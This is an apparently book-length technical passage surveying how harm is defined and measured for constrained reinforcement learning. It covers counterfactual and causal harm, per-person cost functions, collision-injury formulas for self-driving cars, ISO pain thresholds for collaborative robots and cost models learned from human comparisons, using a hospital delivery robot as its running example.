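Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility where Richens and colleagues use a default action. In their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The person's utility ends up below the default level.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

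Whether failing to help is a harm depends on the default level. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters can expect a tip, the default includes it, so the customer has harmed the waiter. In countries where waiters can't expect one, the customer has only failed to benefit the waiter. Richens and colleagues reach a similar answer by changing the default action.

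When checking the alternative action, the second condition lets one hold other facts at the values they actually had. Suppose the robot wakes Ana at 2:00, and a nurse would otherwise have woken her at 2:01. Under a simple comparison with what would have happened without the robot, it did almost no harm, since Ana would have lost her sleep anyway. But if one holds fixed the fact that the nurse did not wake her, Ana would have slept on without the robot, so the robot harmed her. The difference could matter in a hospital with two robots. If each would have woken Ana had the other not done so, neither counts as harming her under the simple comparison.

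Richens and colleagues can get the same answer from a variant of their formula that ignores the robot's effect on the nurse. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller no principle for choosing which effects to ignore. The reply is that this choice is part of defining the question, just as researchers running a drug trial have to specify what they are comparing the drug with.

The counterfactual and causal definitions can disagree, most clearly when a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. If the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, the counterfactual formula gives zero harm because it compares the prescription with itself. Under the causal definition, the doctor did harm because the patient is below the default level and would have been better off without the drug. Richens and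 colleagues reply that a default action is only a point of comparison and need not be the right thing to do. If the default is no treatment, the counterfactual formula gives a positive harm.

That answers the objection, but it also shows how a designer could choose the wrong default. If a hospital uses its own protocol as the default, a robot that follows the protocol gets a cost of zero, whatever happens to Ana.

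The causal definition also has difficulties. It only classifies whether harm occurred, so it would give a cost of 0 or 1. Beckers and colleagues have a separate quantitative version, which, as Richens and colleagues describe it, takes the largest harm over all the alternatives. For the two treatments, this version compares each patient's outcome with the outcome under the best treatment available for that patient. If allergy, resistance to Treatment 1 and natural recovery are independent, as in Richens and colleagues' model, 16% of patients would die on Treatment 1 but live on Treatment 2, and for another 16% the reverse is true. Both treatments then have the same expected harm, so the difference found with the counterfactual formula disappears.

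Whether an action harmed someone can also depend on which alternatives the modeller includes. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob, to avoid a worse crash into a stationary car. If the only alternative was to carry on, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because carrying on would have been worse. If the car could also have alerted Bob, and Bob is right that he would have steered clear, the car strictly harmed him. The definition doesn't settle whether the model should include the alert, but applying it shows that this is what the manufacturer and Bob disagree about.

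### Counterfactual harm as a training constraint

Constrained training works poorly when a violation is unavoidable. If a vehicle starts too close to a wall to stop, no policy can bring the cost to zero, and the multiplier keeps rising. In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) avoid this by counting as cost only the harm the agent causes beyond what a default policy would cause. In their experiments, the default policy is to brake as hard as possible.

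At each state the agent visits, their algorithm reruns the simulation for four or five steps with the brakes on and the same random disturbances. A learned estimate covers what would happen after that. The harm is

max(0, worst violation under the agent's policy − max(0, worst violation under braking))

and the constraint requires the largest harm in a run to be zero on average. The inner maximum means that the agent doesn't have to keep further from obstacles than braking would, as long as it doesn't hit them. The comparison looks beyond the next step because a vehicle may be doomed to crash several steps before it does.

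Vaskov and colleagues tested this in simulation with a rover on a track with uncertain grip and a tractor-trailer parking in tight spaces. They ran 20,000 trials for each, including many that started where braking could not prevent a violation. "Success" is the share of agents that reached the goal safely from starts where braking would have been safe.

| Constraint | Rover: success | Rover: any harm | Trailer: success | Trailer: any harm |
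|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues' 0-or-1 cost | 95% | 6% | 90% | 18% |
| Violations no more frequent than under braking, on average | 97% | 4% | 92% | 19% |
| Amount of counterfactual harm | 96% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| Probability of counterfactual harm | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |

Counterfactual constraints did best on both tasks. Limiting the probability of harm worked better for the rover, and limiting the amount of harm worked better for the trailer. The differences in success were small. The differences in harm were larger, but harm was measured by the quantity that the counterfactual methods were trained to reduce. The extra simulation added 5% to training time for the rover and 25% for the trailer. Neither task had a person in the way, and "harm" meant leaving the track or hitting an obstacle.

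If the designer measures everyone's harm against the same default policy, following that policy gives everyone a cost of zero, so at least one policy satisfies all the per-person limits, however strict they are. When Ben's limit fell to 1 in the earlier example, no policy satisfied both his limit and Ana's. If the default had been "stay in the dock", staying in the dock would have satisfied both. But the medicine still wouldn't arrive, and the limits wouldn't protect anyone from harm that the default policy itself causes.

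### What the data can establish

Counterfactual harm depends on what the same person's outcome would have been under two different actions, and nobody can observe both. A randomised trial of Treatment 2 shows that 50% of untreated patients survive and 20% of treated patients die. It doesn't show how many of those who died would have lived. Without a causal model, the trial only limits the possibilities:

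max(0, P(Y_0 = 1) − P(Y_a = 1)) ≤ P(Y_0 = 1, Y_a = 0) ≤ min(P(Y_0 = 1), P(Y_a = 0))

Y_0 is the outcome without treatment, Y_a is the outcome with treatment a, and 1 means survival. Each treatment's harm lies between 0 and 0.2, so the trial alone can't show that one treatment's harm is 0 and the other's is 0.1.

Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound in place of the unknown harm. This is a cautious way to enforce a limit, because if the bound is within the limit, so is the true harm. However, it can also rule out harmless actions. A limit of 0.1 would forbid both treatments, including the one that never kills anybody.

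Further assumptions can narrow the range. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies software that gives an expert a shortlist of answers and requires them to pick one. The software does harm when an expert who would have been right alone gets the answer wrong with the shortlist. If shortening the list never turns a right answer into a wrong one as long as the right answer is still on it, then harm occurs only when the expert would have been right alone and the shortlist omits the right answer. Researchers can count those cases from experts' unaided answers, before anyone uses the software.

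No experiment can verify that assumption, because it concerns two answers by the same expert to the same case under identical conditions. A weaker assumption, that experts are right at least as often *on average* with a shorter list containing the right answer, can be tested, but it gives only a range for the harm. Suppose that in 3 of 100 cases the expert was right alone but the list omitted the answer, and in 10 the expert was wrong alone but the list included it. The harm is at least 3%. Under the weaker assumption, lists that include the answer can't make more right answers wrong than they correct. They can correct at most 10, so the harm is at most 13%.

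Vaskov and colleagues avoid the problem by using a simulator, which can replay the same disturbances with a different action. A hospital could simulate the robot's wheels and brakes this way, but it could hardly simulate Ana's sleep.

### Harm as lost prospects

Another approach measures harm by what a person can still achieve afterwards. A value function V gives the total reward someone can expect from a given state onward. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari and colleagues give the agent a probability distribution over other agents' possible value functions, since it may not know what the others want. In one version, when the agent finishes its task in state s', it receives an extra reward proportional to the average, over that distribution, of

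min(V(s'), V(s_0))

where s_0 is the state in which it started. Reducing V below its starting level lowers the reward, and raising V above that level earns nothing extra.

A per-person cost follows from this with one line of algebra, because

min(V_i(s'), V_i(s_0)) = V_i(s_0) − max(0, V_i(s_0) − V_i(s'))

The agent can't change V_i(s_0), so maximising the left side is the same as minimising the last term. As an illustration, which is not in their paper, a designer could therefore set

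c_i = max(0, V_i(s_0) − V_i(s'))

when the task ends, and zero at every earlier step so as not to count the same loss repeatedly. If the last action can lead to several end states, c_i(s,a) is the average over them. The baseline here is the starting state, with the faults described above. Replacing V_i(s_0) with the value Ana would have had under a default policy would address them.

In the 2021 preprint of the paper, Alamdari and colleagues warn that the agent might still cause harm while "doing just enough good to counterbalance" it. The formula caps each value function separately, so good done to Ben can cancel harm to Ana only if one function covers them both, which they allow. Suppose a delivery lowers Ana's prospects from 10 to 6 and raises Ben's from 10 to 14. A pooled function stays at 20, so there is no penalty. With separate functions, Ben's gain adds nothing, and Ana's loss brings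 a penalty of 4 times the weight the designer gives her. A large enough reward for the delivery can still outweigh that penalty. A separate limit on Ana's cost prevents both kinds of offsetting. If her limit is 2, her cost of 4 exceeds it, and neither Ben's gain nor the reward enters her constraint.

A benefit to one person can still offset a harm to the same person. If the robot ruins Ana's sleep but brings her a painkiller, V_Ana may not change at all. Whether the painkiller makes up for the lost sleep at least depends only on Ana, though she might want separate limits on lost sleep and pain.

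### Considerate agents in small worlds

Alamdari and colleagues tested their approach in gridworlds, simple simulations in which agents move between squares. In the kitchen experiments, one agent prepared a meal and another used the kitchen afterwards. These runs used the version that rewards the other agent's expected value without a cap, so the first agent could also gain by helping. A comparison set of agents followed an approach based on Krakovna and colleagues' work and considered only how well they could do the next task themselves. The table gives the extra steps for the first agent, then for the second.

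| Task | No consideration | Considers itself in the next task | Considers the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad: close the fridge | 0, can't finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut: clean up allergens | 0, can't finish | 1, can't finish | 2, 0 |
| Salt: put the shaker back | 0, can't finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies: preheat the oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

The last two columns differ on the peanut and salt tasks. In both, the agent leaves the kitchen suited to someone like itself. An agent without allergies cleans the kitchen but doesn't disinfect it, and a tall agent may put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter one takes longer to get it.

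A different test uses the capped version. Six agents want to play with a doll, and the first agent can move it. Without the cap, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of the others, but with the cap it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would put agent 6 at a disadvantage and bring no credit for helping the rest.

Another experiment shows how concern for one agent can leave another worse off. Agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path to the exit and loses 20 points whenever someone crosses it. When the first agent gives agent 2's welfare a weight of 10, the first agent spends 50 points on a fence, which forces agent 3 to take a longer path. A strict limit on harm to agent 3 would forbid the fence if harm were measured against agent 3's starting prospects, but not if it were measured against a world in which nobody walks through other people's gardens, because agent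 3 would then have lost nothing.

The other agents act only after the first has finished, so the measure misses any suffering that is over by then. If the robot wakes Ana and she is asleep again when it docks, her prospects may be unchanged. The preprint by Alamdari and colleagues has a version for agents that act at the same time, in which the first agent's reward includes a share of the others' rewards as they arise. In one example, two agents needed the same key to build a box. When the first agent gave no weight to the other's reward, it left with the key and scored −24, while the second scored −123. When the weight was just over 0.01, the first agent spent one extra step returning the key, and the scores became −25 and −33.

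In nearly all these experiments, the designers told the first agent exactly what the others valued. The results therefore show what an agent does with the right value functions, and Alamdari and colleagues warn that wrong ones could lead it to do harm. To apply this approach to Ana, somebody would first have to obtain her value function, V_Ana.

### Projecting the agent's own reward onto others

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) avoids defining harm for each person by having the agent draw on its own experience. The agent first learns how much reward to expect from each action in each state. To estimate how another agent is doing, it constructs a state in which the two have swapped places and estimates the reward it could expect there. It then chooses actions using a weighted average of its own expected reward and this estimate. The weight on its own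 reward is called "selfishness", and a value of 1 gives ordinary learning with no concern for others.

In one gridworld, a robot shared a room with a cat, and either could injure the other in a collision. Less selfish robots injured the cat less often. They also learned more slowly and at first survived for less time, because an injured cat left the room, which removed the only danger to the robot. In another gridworld, a robot and a human collected batteries worth 1.0 for the first, 0.9 for the second and so on. They split the batteries most equally when the robot's selfishness was 0.5. At 1, the robot hoarded batteries, and at 0.25 it took fewer than the human.

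Projection works in these worlds because the designers gave both parties the same interests. A collision is bad for both the robot and the cat, and the human's batteries lose value on the same scale as the robot's. Bussmann and colleagues point out that projection fails when interests differ. For example, a robot may benefit from plugging itself into a wall socket, but a cat wouldn't, and two people can disagree about whether a food is disgusting or delicious. They suggest letting the other party signal when the agent has misjudged them, or having the agent infer their aims from their behaviour.

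The risk with per-person costs is greatest where the agent has no equivalent of the harm. A delivery robot can learn from its own collisions that collisions are bad, and might reasonably infer that they are bad for Ana too. But it doesn't sleep, so it couldn't learn from its own experience that a noisy trolley at 2:00 matters to her. It would set that cost to zero, which for noise has the same effect as leaving her off the list.

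## Cost functions written by hand

Once a designer has decided what counts as harm and chosen a baseline to measure it from, they can write the cost function as a formula over things the agent can measure. The simplest formula gives a cost of 1 for every step in which the agent does something forbidden and 0 for every other step. Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, uses this form by default.

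### A cost of 1 for every forbidden step

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes tasks in which a robot crosses a cluttered floor to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The robot must stay out of marked hazard areas and avoid touching things such as vases, pillars and moving objects called gremlins. The simulator outputs a separate cost for each kind of object, as well as an overall cost. Ray and colleagues used only the overall cost in their experiments, which was 1 in any step where the robot violated any of these constraints, and set a single limit on its total.

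Later benchmarks have mostly kept this form. In the speed-limit tasks of *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the cost is 1 whenever the robot exceeds the limit, whether by a little or a lot. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) uses yes-or-no costs for speeding, leaving the permitted area and touching the ground with the wrong limb. It also has some graded costs, such as one that grows as the robot goes deeper into a hazard area. Each task still has one cost function and one limit.

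Roy and colleagues recommend yes-or-no costs because they are easy to check and let a limit be read as a rate. But these costs ignore how severe the harm is. Suppose the hospital robot brushes against Ben's sleeve for ten time steps, then hits Chloe at full speed and bounces off within one step. Because the formula counts the steps a contact lasts, Ben's contact has a cost of 10 and Chloe's has a cost of 1. If the engineers make each step half as long, the same contact with Ben has a cost of 20.

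A hand-written cost function can assign a lower cost to worse behaviour. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 for each time step it spends within a metre of Ana's bed, two metres of its route lie in that zone, and there are ten time steps a second. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot is in the zone for 40 steps, and at 2 metres per second, for only 10. Speeding up cuts the cost by three quarters, though a collision at the higher speed would be much worse.

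A single overall cost also doesn't record who was hurt. If the robot bumps into Ana and Ben in the same step, the cost is still 1. Safety Gym already keeps a separate cost for each kind of object, and a designer could easily do the same for each person. Recording how severe the harm was would require a different formula.

Ray and colleagues acknowledge the broader criticism that hand-written rules may miss some unsafe behaviour or accidentally encourage harm. They reply that constraints work just as well with costs learned from people. They also conjecture that a cost function will often be useful beyond the task it was written for, because a cost for hitting a human is relevant whatever the robot is told to build.

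### From a collision to a number

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, give a formula that does grade harm, and does so for each person separately. Their self-driving car generates many possible paths and calculates a risk for every road user on every path:

risk = p × H

Here p is the probability of a collision with that road user, and H is the harm it would do them, from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts the road user's position at each moment as a normal distribution around their most likely path. The planner then calculates p as the probability that the vehicle and the road user will overlap.

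The harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's velocity. For road users A and B, with masses m and speeds v, meeting at an angle α, the change for A is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

This follows from conservation of momentum if the two move off together after the impact. The square root is their relative speed just before the impact. Each one's velocity changes by that speed multiplied by the *other's* share of the total mass, so the lighter one's velocity changes more.

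For example, a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) strikes a 75 kg pedestrian crossing at 1 metre per second. Their paths meet at a right angle, so cos α is 0 and the relative speed is √(100 + 1), or about 10.05 metres per second.

| | Share of relative speed | Change in velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1,500 / 1,575 = 0.952 | 9.6 m/s |
| Car | 75 / 1,575 = 0.048 | 0.5 m/s |

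The pedestrian's change is 20 times the car's, because the car is 20 times as heavy. A second formula turns the change in velocity into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c_0 − c_1 Δv − c_area))

This is a logistic curve, which rises from near 0 to near 1 in an S shape. It gives the probability of an injury rated MAIS3+, meaning that the person's worst injury is at least "serious" on a standard medical scale. The constant c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the curve to US crash records, once for people inside vehicles and once for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists.

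The paper doesn't print the fitted coefficients but refers readers to the planner's published code. With made-up values of c_0 = 5, c_1 = 0.4 and c_area = 0, the pedestrian's harm is 0.24. If the car halves its speed, the harm falls to 0.045, less than a fifth as much. If the same curve applied to someone in the car, their harm would be 0.008. A yes-or-no cost would be 1 in all three cases.

The curve measures only how likely a serious injury is, so an impact certain to break a thigh bone and one certain to kill would both have a harm of 1. Geisslinger and colleagues say they deliberately avoid ruling on whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. They also leave out property damage, and the formula doesn't include fright or delay. A per-person limit built on this formula would therefore cover only serious injury in collisions.

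### Fitting the formula into a constrained problem

The collision probability changes along a path, but the planner needs one risk per person for the whole path, so it uses the highest value of p × H at any moment. Suppose the harm is constant and the car has a 2% chance of overlapping with a cyclist at each of ten moments. The maximum is 2%, which is too low if the moments are partly separate chances of a crash. Adding the probabilities would give 20%, which is too high if the ten are mostly the same possible crash. The true figure is between the two, so taking the maximum is the optimistic choice.

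Costs in a constrained Markov decision process add up over time, so a designer who used p × H as the cost of each step would get the 20%. If the simulator produces collisions as often as they really happen, one way to avoid this is to drop p and set c_i to H on the step when person i is hit and to 0 otherwise. The expectation in the constraint then weights H by the probability of a collision. But collisions are rare, so the agent gets less to learn from than it would with p in the formula, which gives near misses a cost too.

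*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) trains a constrained reinforcement learning agent with a cost based on Geisslinger and colleagues' measure of risk. Although the agent uses collision probabilities, it met so few dangerous moments in recorded traffic that Li and Okhrin had it relearn from those moments more often. They report that it reduced this risk more than the methods they compared it with, while still driving well. The calculation includes separate numbers for each person, but its last step merges them into one cost, with one limit for everyone.

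Work in this field often merges the risks to different people. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses one injury curve for the people in the car behind and another for those in the car in front, applies the same momentum argument, and combines the two into a single injury risk.

Geisslinger and colleagues also merge the numbers, but they first apply something closer to a harm limit. Their planner has a "maximum acceptable risk" and may choose a path above it only when no valid path is available. It then ignores comfort and progress and considers only risk. (The hospital robot needed a fallback rule like this when no route met every limit.) They leave the threshold's value to public debate.

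The planner chooses the permitted path with the lowest weighted sum of several terms. These terms cover comfort, progress, the average risk, the average difference in risk between pairs of people, and the worst harm anyone could suffer, however improbable. Another term reduces the weight on people who are responsible for the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule.

The term for differences can do something odd. Imagine two paths with the same worst possible harm and nobody at fault:

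| | Risk to first cyclist | Risk to second cyclist | Average | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 2% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Path 2 | 2% | 1.5% | 1.75% | 0.5% | 2.25% |

With equal weights, the planner chooses Path 2, which endangers the second cyclist without helping the first. Separate limits would never create an incentive to do that.

### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded from real roads and some constructed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimises only the risk to its own car and a "standard" one that ignores risk. For each group of road users, they looked at the 100 highest risks.

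The ethical planner's own car faced about the same risk as the selfish planner's, but everyone else faced less. Risk fell most for pedestrians and cyclists, who still faced the highest risks of any group because a collision does them more harm.

The simulated accidents gave a less clear result. Overall harm followed the same pattern as risk, but the ethical and selfish planners caused about the same harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of accidents and to inaccuracies in the risk model. That is plausible, but it means the evidence of a benefit to the most vulnerable group rests on the calculated risks. The harm from each simulated accident is also calculated, so the comparison can test whether the planner follows its formula but not whether the formula estimates injuries correctly.

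The other road users in these scenarios followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility term out of the test.

### Leaving out age and sex

Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left age, sex and quality of life out of the harm formula, in line with the recommendations of ethics committees and the law in many countries.

Predicting how badly an impact would injure someone is different from deciding whose life is worth more, which nobody wants a car to do. Older people are generally more fragile. Suppose a certain impact seriously injures 10% of younger adults and 40% of older ones, and the crash records contain equal numbers of each. A curve fitted to everyone gives a harm of 0.25. With a 2% chance of collision, the estimated risk is 0.5% for everybody. The true risk is 0.2% for a younger adult and 0.8% for an older one, so a limit of 0.5% fails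 to protect the older person while appearing to treat both the same.

Body mass is the only personal characteristic in the formula, and it barely changes the result. If the pedestrian in the earlier example were a 25 kg child, the change in velocity would be 9.9 metres per second instead of 9.6, an increase of about 3%.

If the formula includes age, a planner that minimises total harm would tend to steer towards whoever is sturdier. Even with separate limits for each person, a higher cost for the older pedestrian would make the car keep further away from them, which could bring it closer to someone else, though only up to that person's own limit. The car would also have to estimate a stranger's age from a camera image in a fraction of a second.

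Sex raises no comparable worry about whose life counts for more, or at least none that many people would defend, and the same argument about measurement applies. If the same impact injures men and women at different rates, a pooled curve is wrong for both.

### Whose estimate of the risk

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that planners of this kind estimate risk only from the automated car's viewpoint. They argue that risk can differ between road users because severity and uncertainty differ. A crash between a car and a truck is worse for the people in the car, and a driver who has the automated car in a blind spot has much less information about where it is going than the car has about the driver.

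Their planner therefore calculates two risks for each pair. One is the risk to the automated car, given the car's information about the other road user. The other is the risk to that road user, given the car's estimate of what they know about the car. The planner can minimise either risk or their average, while also trying to keep the car to its route and speed.

The tests used 683 simulated scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge and 65 from recorded traffic on a US highway. Compared with a car that minimised only its own risk, a car that minimised the average risk reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%, but raised its own by 7.5% to 8.7%. In one left turn at a T-junction, the car that minimised only its own risk went ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the car that balanced the risks waited for the vehicle to pass.

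Minimising only the risk to others worked worst overall. It exposed the automated car to much more danger and didn't consistently make others much safer than balancing did.

Tolksdorf and colleagues are right that Geisslinger and colleagues' planner doesn't account for the asymmetry in uncertainty, but wrong that it doesn't account for the one in severity. The planner calculates p from its own predictions and has no estimate of what anyone else can see. But it treats severity very asymmetrically, because its speed formula gives the pedestrian a change of 9.6 metres per second and the car 0.5, and it then uses a separate injury curve for unprotected people.

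The researchers' experiments test the severity argument only weakly. They measure severity by kinetic energy, which behaved very differently when they switched to the other road user's viewpoint. To keep the two viewpoints comparable, they only partly switched the speeds. They expect a more suitable severity model to make the risks more unequal. The uncertainty of other road users is also partly assumed. Models of what other drivers know are at an early stage, so the researchers set this uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high, with the same level for everyone in a scenario.

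The severity model in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) covers each vehicle with overlapping circles, so that the front, middle and rear can have different severity functions. A blow to a driver's door can then count for more than one to the bumper, and a per-person cost could use the same feature. The circles extend slightly beyond the vehicle, so the method errs on the side of caution by overestimating the chance of a collision. Its treatment of severity is not similarly cautious, because when several pairs of circles overlap, the method averages their severities, and the average may be well below the worst of them.

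A lower risk from the second viewpoint, that of the other drivers, means that a crash would have seemed less likely to someone with their information. This is different from the actual chance of a crash. The other vehicles in these simulations follow fixed paths, so what their drivers know cannot change whether they are hit. On a real road, perceived and actual risk are connected, because a driver who is taken by surprise may swerve or brake too late.

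For a harm limit, the designer has to choose whether c_i measures expected injury or alarm. The best estimate of expected injury uses all the available information, no matter who has it, while alarm depends on the person's own information. Suppose the hospital robot rolls up behind Chloe and stops a metre short, as planned. Her expected injury is close to zero, but she may still be badly frightened when she turns round. Two cost functions for Chloe, each with its own limit, would cover both injury and alarm.

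### Pain thresholds as limits

At the speed of a hospital robot, a collision is more likely to hurt than to cause serious injury. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people without fences. It lists maximum forces and pressures for 29 places on the body, based on measurements of people. The limits are meant to keep accidental contact from going beyond the onset of pain. In 2025 ISO moved the requirements for these robots into the second part of its main industrial robot standard, ISO 10218.

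Many of the 2016 numbers had a weak basis. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, say that the preliminary limits came from a literature survey and that nobody had checked them in experiments on people.

Researchers at the Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg then measured new limits. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions With Collaborative Robots* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) reports tests on 112 people at 28 body locations. For pinching, a machine pressed slowly on the spot until the volunteer used a switch to signal slight pain. For impacts, a pendulum struck the same place a little faster each time until the volunteer said stop. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they wouldn't tense up before each blow. The doctors ruled out the neck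 muscle as too dangerous to strike, so the researchers estimated its limit from the temple.

Men and women had different pain thresholds only at some locations. Where sex had a statistically significant effect in at least two of the four test conditions, the researchers accounted for it in the limit, and the model gives men the higher threshold. The limits they propose are for a workforce that is 70% men. On a hospital ward where most nurses are women, the same model would give lower limits at those locations, so a robot using the proposed limits would be allowed to press too hard there.

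### What a percentile limit means for the people below it

The researchers set each limit at the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, as ISO/TS 15066 does for pinching by fairly sharp surfaces. Contact right at the limit is painful for three quarters of people, because their thresholds are below it, and painless only for the least sensitive quarter.

In *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, Park, Han and colleagues (2019) measured the pressure at which pain began at 15 locations on the bodies of 90 Korean men. They give enough detail to show how far below the limit some people's thresholds are. The table shows the thresholds in newtons per square centimetre.

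| | 10th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 62.8 | 93.9 | 123.8 |
| Neck muscle | 46.9 | 86.4 | 133.7 |
| Shoulder joint | 38.4 | 65.8 | 92.9 |
| Arm nerve | 42.2 | 60.2 | 77.5 |
| Back of the hand | 129.4 | 188.5 | 233.9 |

A harm limit set at the 75th percentile is too high for a man at the 10th percentile, who feels pain in his neck at about a third of the pressure it allows.

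The best defence of limits based on pain is that pain starts at lower loads than injury. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling starts at about three times the load at which pain starts. They think pain may be too strict a standard, since it makes robots slow. Park and colleagues took 4,050 photographs of their volunteers' skin and found only mild marks, such as dents and redness, with four cases of scratching.

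But in both studies each volunteer stopped at their own threshold. Sensitive volunteers never received the pressure that a 75th-percentile limit permits, so neither study shows that that pressure would leave them unharmed. For the neck, the margin looks thin. The most sensitive 5% of Park and colleagues' volunteers felt pain at 39.1 or less, and three times 39.1 is 117, below the 75th percentile of 133.7. This comparison is rough, because the factor of three comes from studies of blunt contact and may not hold for an individual or for pressure from a small, hard surface.

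Characteristics other than sex also matter. In Park and colleagues' study, men under 30 had lower pain thresholds than older men at all 15 locations, by up to about a third. Heavier men had higher thresholds at the shoulder and neck and lower ones at the back of the hand. Behrens and colleagues, relying on other studies, treat age and body mass as less important than sex and leave them out. Park and colleagues had only 30 men over 30 and none over 50, so their result on age needs confirming in a larger group. It does suggest that people who are more easily injured may not feel pain more easily, so a formula that raised older people's costs because of their fragility could be wrong about who is most sensitive to pain.

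Neither group of volunteers resembles the patients on a ward, such as Ana, who is in hospital because she is ill. Behrens and colleagues recruited people of working age and excluded anyone with a medical condition that could have caused complications or biased the results. Park and colleagues excluded people with acute or chronic illnesses.

If a person's pressure threshold for pain were known, her cost function would be simple to write. The designer would divide the pressure of each contact by that threshold and set the limit to 1. The limit would have to apply to each contact separately, as the ISO limits do, not to an expected total.

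If the hospital doesn't know her threshold, it can use a lower percentile. In Park and colleagues' data for the forehead, moving from the 75th percentile to the 5th reduces the permitted pressure from 123.8 to 58.9. In the simple impact model that Behrens and colleagues used to plan their tests, peak force is proportional to impact speed. If pressure scales with force and the same ratio holds for impacts, the robot would have to move at slightly less than half the speed. Even then, one man in twenty would feel pain at the limit. The hospital could do better by measuring each patient's threshold, but that means pressing on them until it hurts, and Chloe would probably not agree to that at the front desk.

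## Cost models learned from people's judgements

The hospital can describe what the robot might do and ask Ana how bad it would be, instead of pressing on her until it hurts. A cost model fitted to her answers would also predict her cost for behaviour she has never judged, including behaviour whose cost nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as pushing a noisy trolley at night. But her answers aren't in units of c_i, and some kinds of answer can't show whether the robot stays within her limit.

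### Three kinds of label

Raters usually judge a whole run, or trajectory, such as one delivery from start to finish. For a chatbot, a run is usually one response to one prompt. The total cost of run x is C(x) = Σ γ^t c(s_t,a_t), so the per-step cost c has to be learned from labels about C.

The most direct label is a severity score, a number the rater gives each run. Training fits the cost model by minimizing the squared difference between C(x) and that score.

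A harmful-or-harmless label asks for less. A common assumption is that

P(x is labelled harmful) = σ(C(x) − d)

where d is the limit and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, the S-shaped curve from the injury formula, with σ(0) = 0.5. A run far over the limit almost always gets the label "harmful", and a run exactly at the limit gets it half the time.

The third kind of label is a comparison, in which the rater says which of two runs is worse. Here the usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

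P(x is judged worse than y) = σ(C(x) − C(y))

If Ana's costs are 4 for Route 1 and 1 for Route 2, she should call Route 1 worse with probability σ(3), or about 95%. Training fits the costs that make the raters' answers most probable. Each time a rater calls run x worse than run y, the loss is −log σ(C(x) − C(y)). This is 0.69 if the model gives the two runs equal costs and 0.05 if it gives x a cost 3 higher than y's.

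Methods can combine these labels. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), people judge pairs of runs or single runs, and the logistic function is one of several functions that can link costs to their answers. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses comparisons of helpfulness and of harmlessness, along with separate yes-or-no answers about harmlessness for each constraint.

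### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons are often easier to make than scores, but they give information only about differences between costs. Adding the same number k to every cost leaves these differences unchanged, because (C(x) + k) − (C(y) + k) = C(x) − C(y). The three rows below therefore fit Ana's comparisons equally well.

| Cost model | Route 1 | Route 2 | Difference | Routes within a limit of 2 |
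|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's true costs | 4 | 1 | 3 | Route 2 |
| Every cost 3 higher | 7 | 4 | 3 | Neither |
| Every cost 3 lower | 1 | −2 | 3 | Both |

However many comparisons Ana makes, they can't determine whether a constant should be added to every run's cost. Adding a constant to every run's reward doesn't change which run is best, so a reward model doesn't need to determine it, but adding one to every run's cost can change which runs exceed a fixed limit.

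The constant can even differ from one situation to another. Latham and Moharrami (2026) point out in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that when people only compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant. In the hospital, if Ana only compares night deliveries with each other and day deliveries with each other, we can't tell from her answers whether night deliveries are worse than day deliveries.

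One option is to limit a difference in cost instead of a total. Latham and Moharrami note that these offsets do not affect a requirement measured against a reference policy. For example, the hospital could require that Ana's expected cost be at most 1 unit higher than it is with the porter who delivers now. But this is a different constraint, and it permits whatever harm the porter already does.

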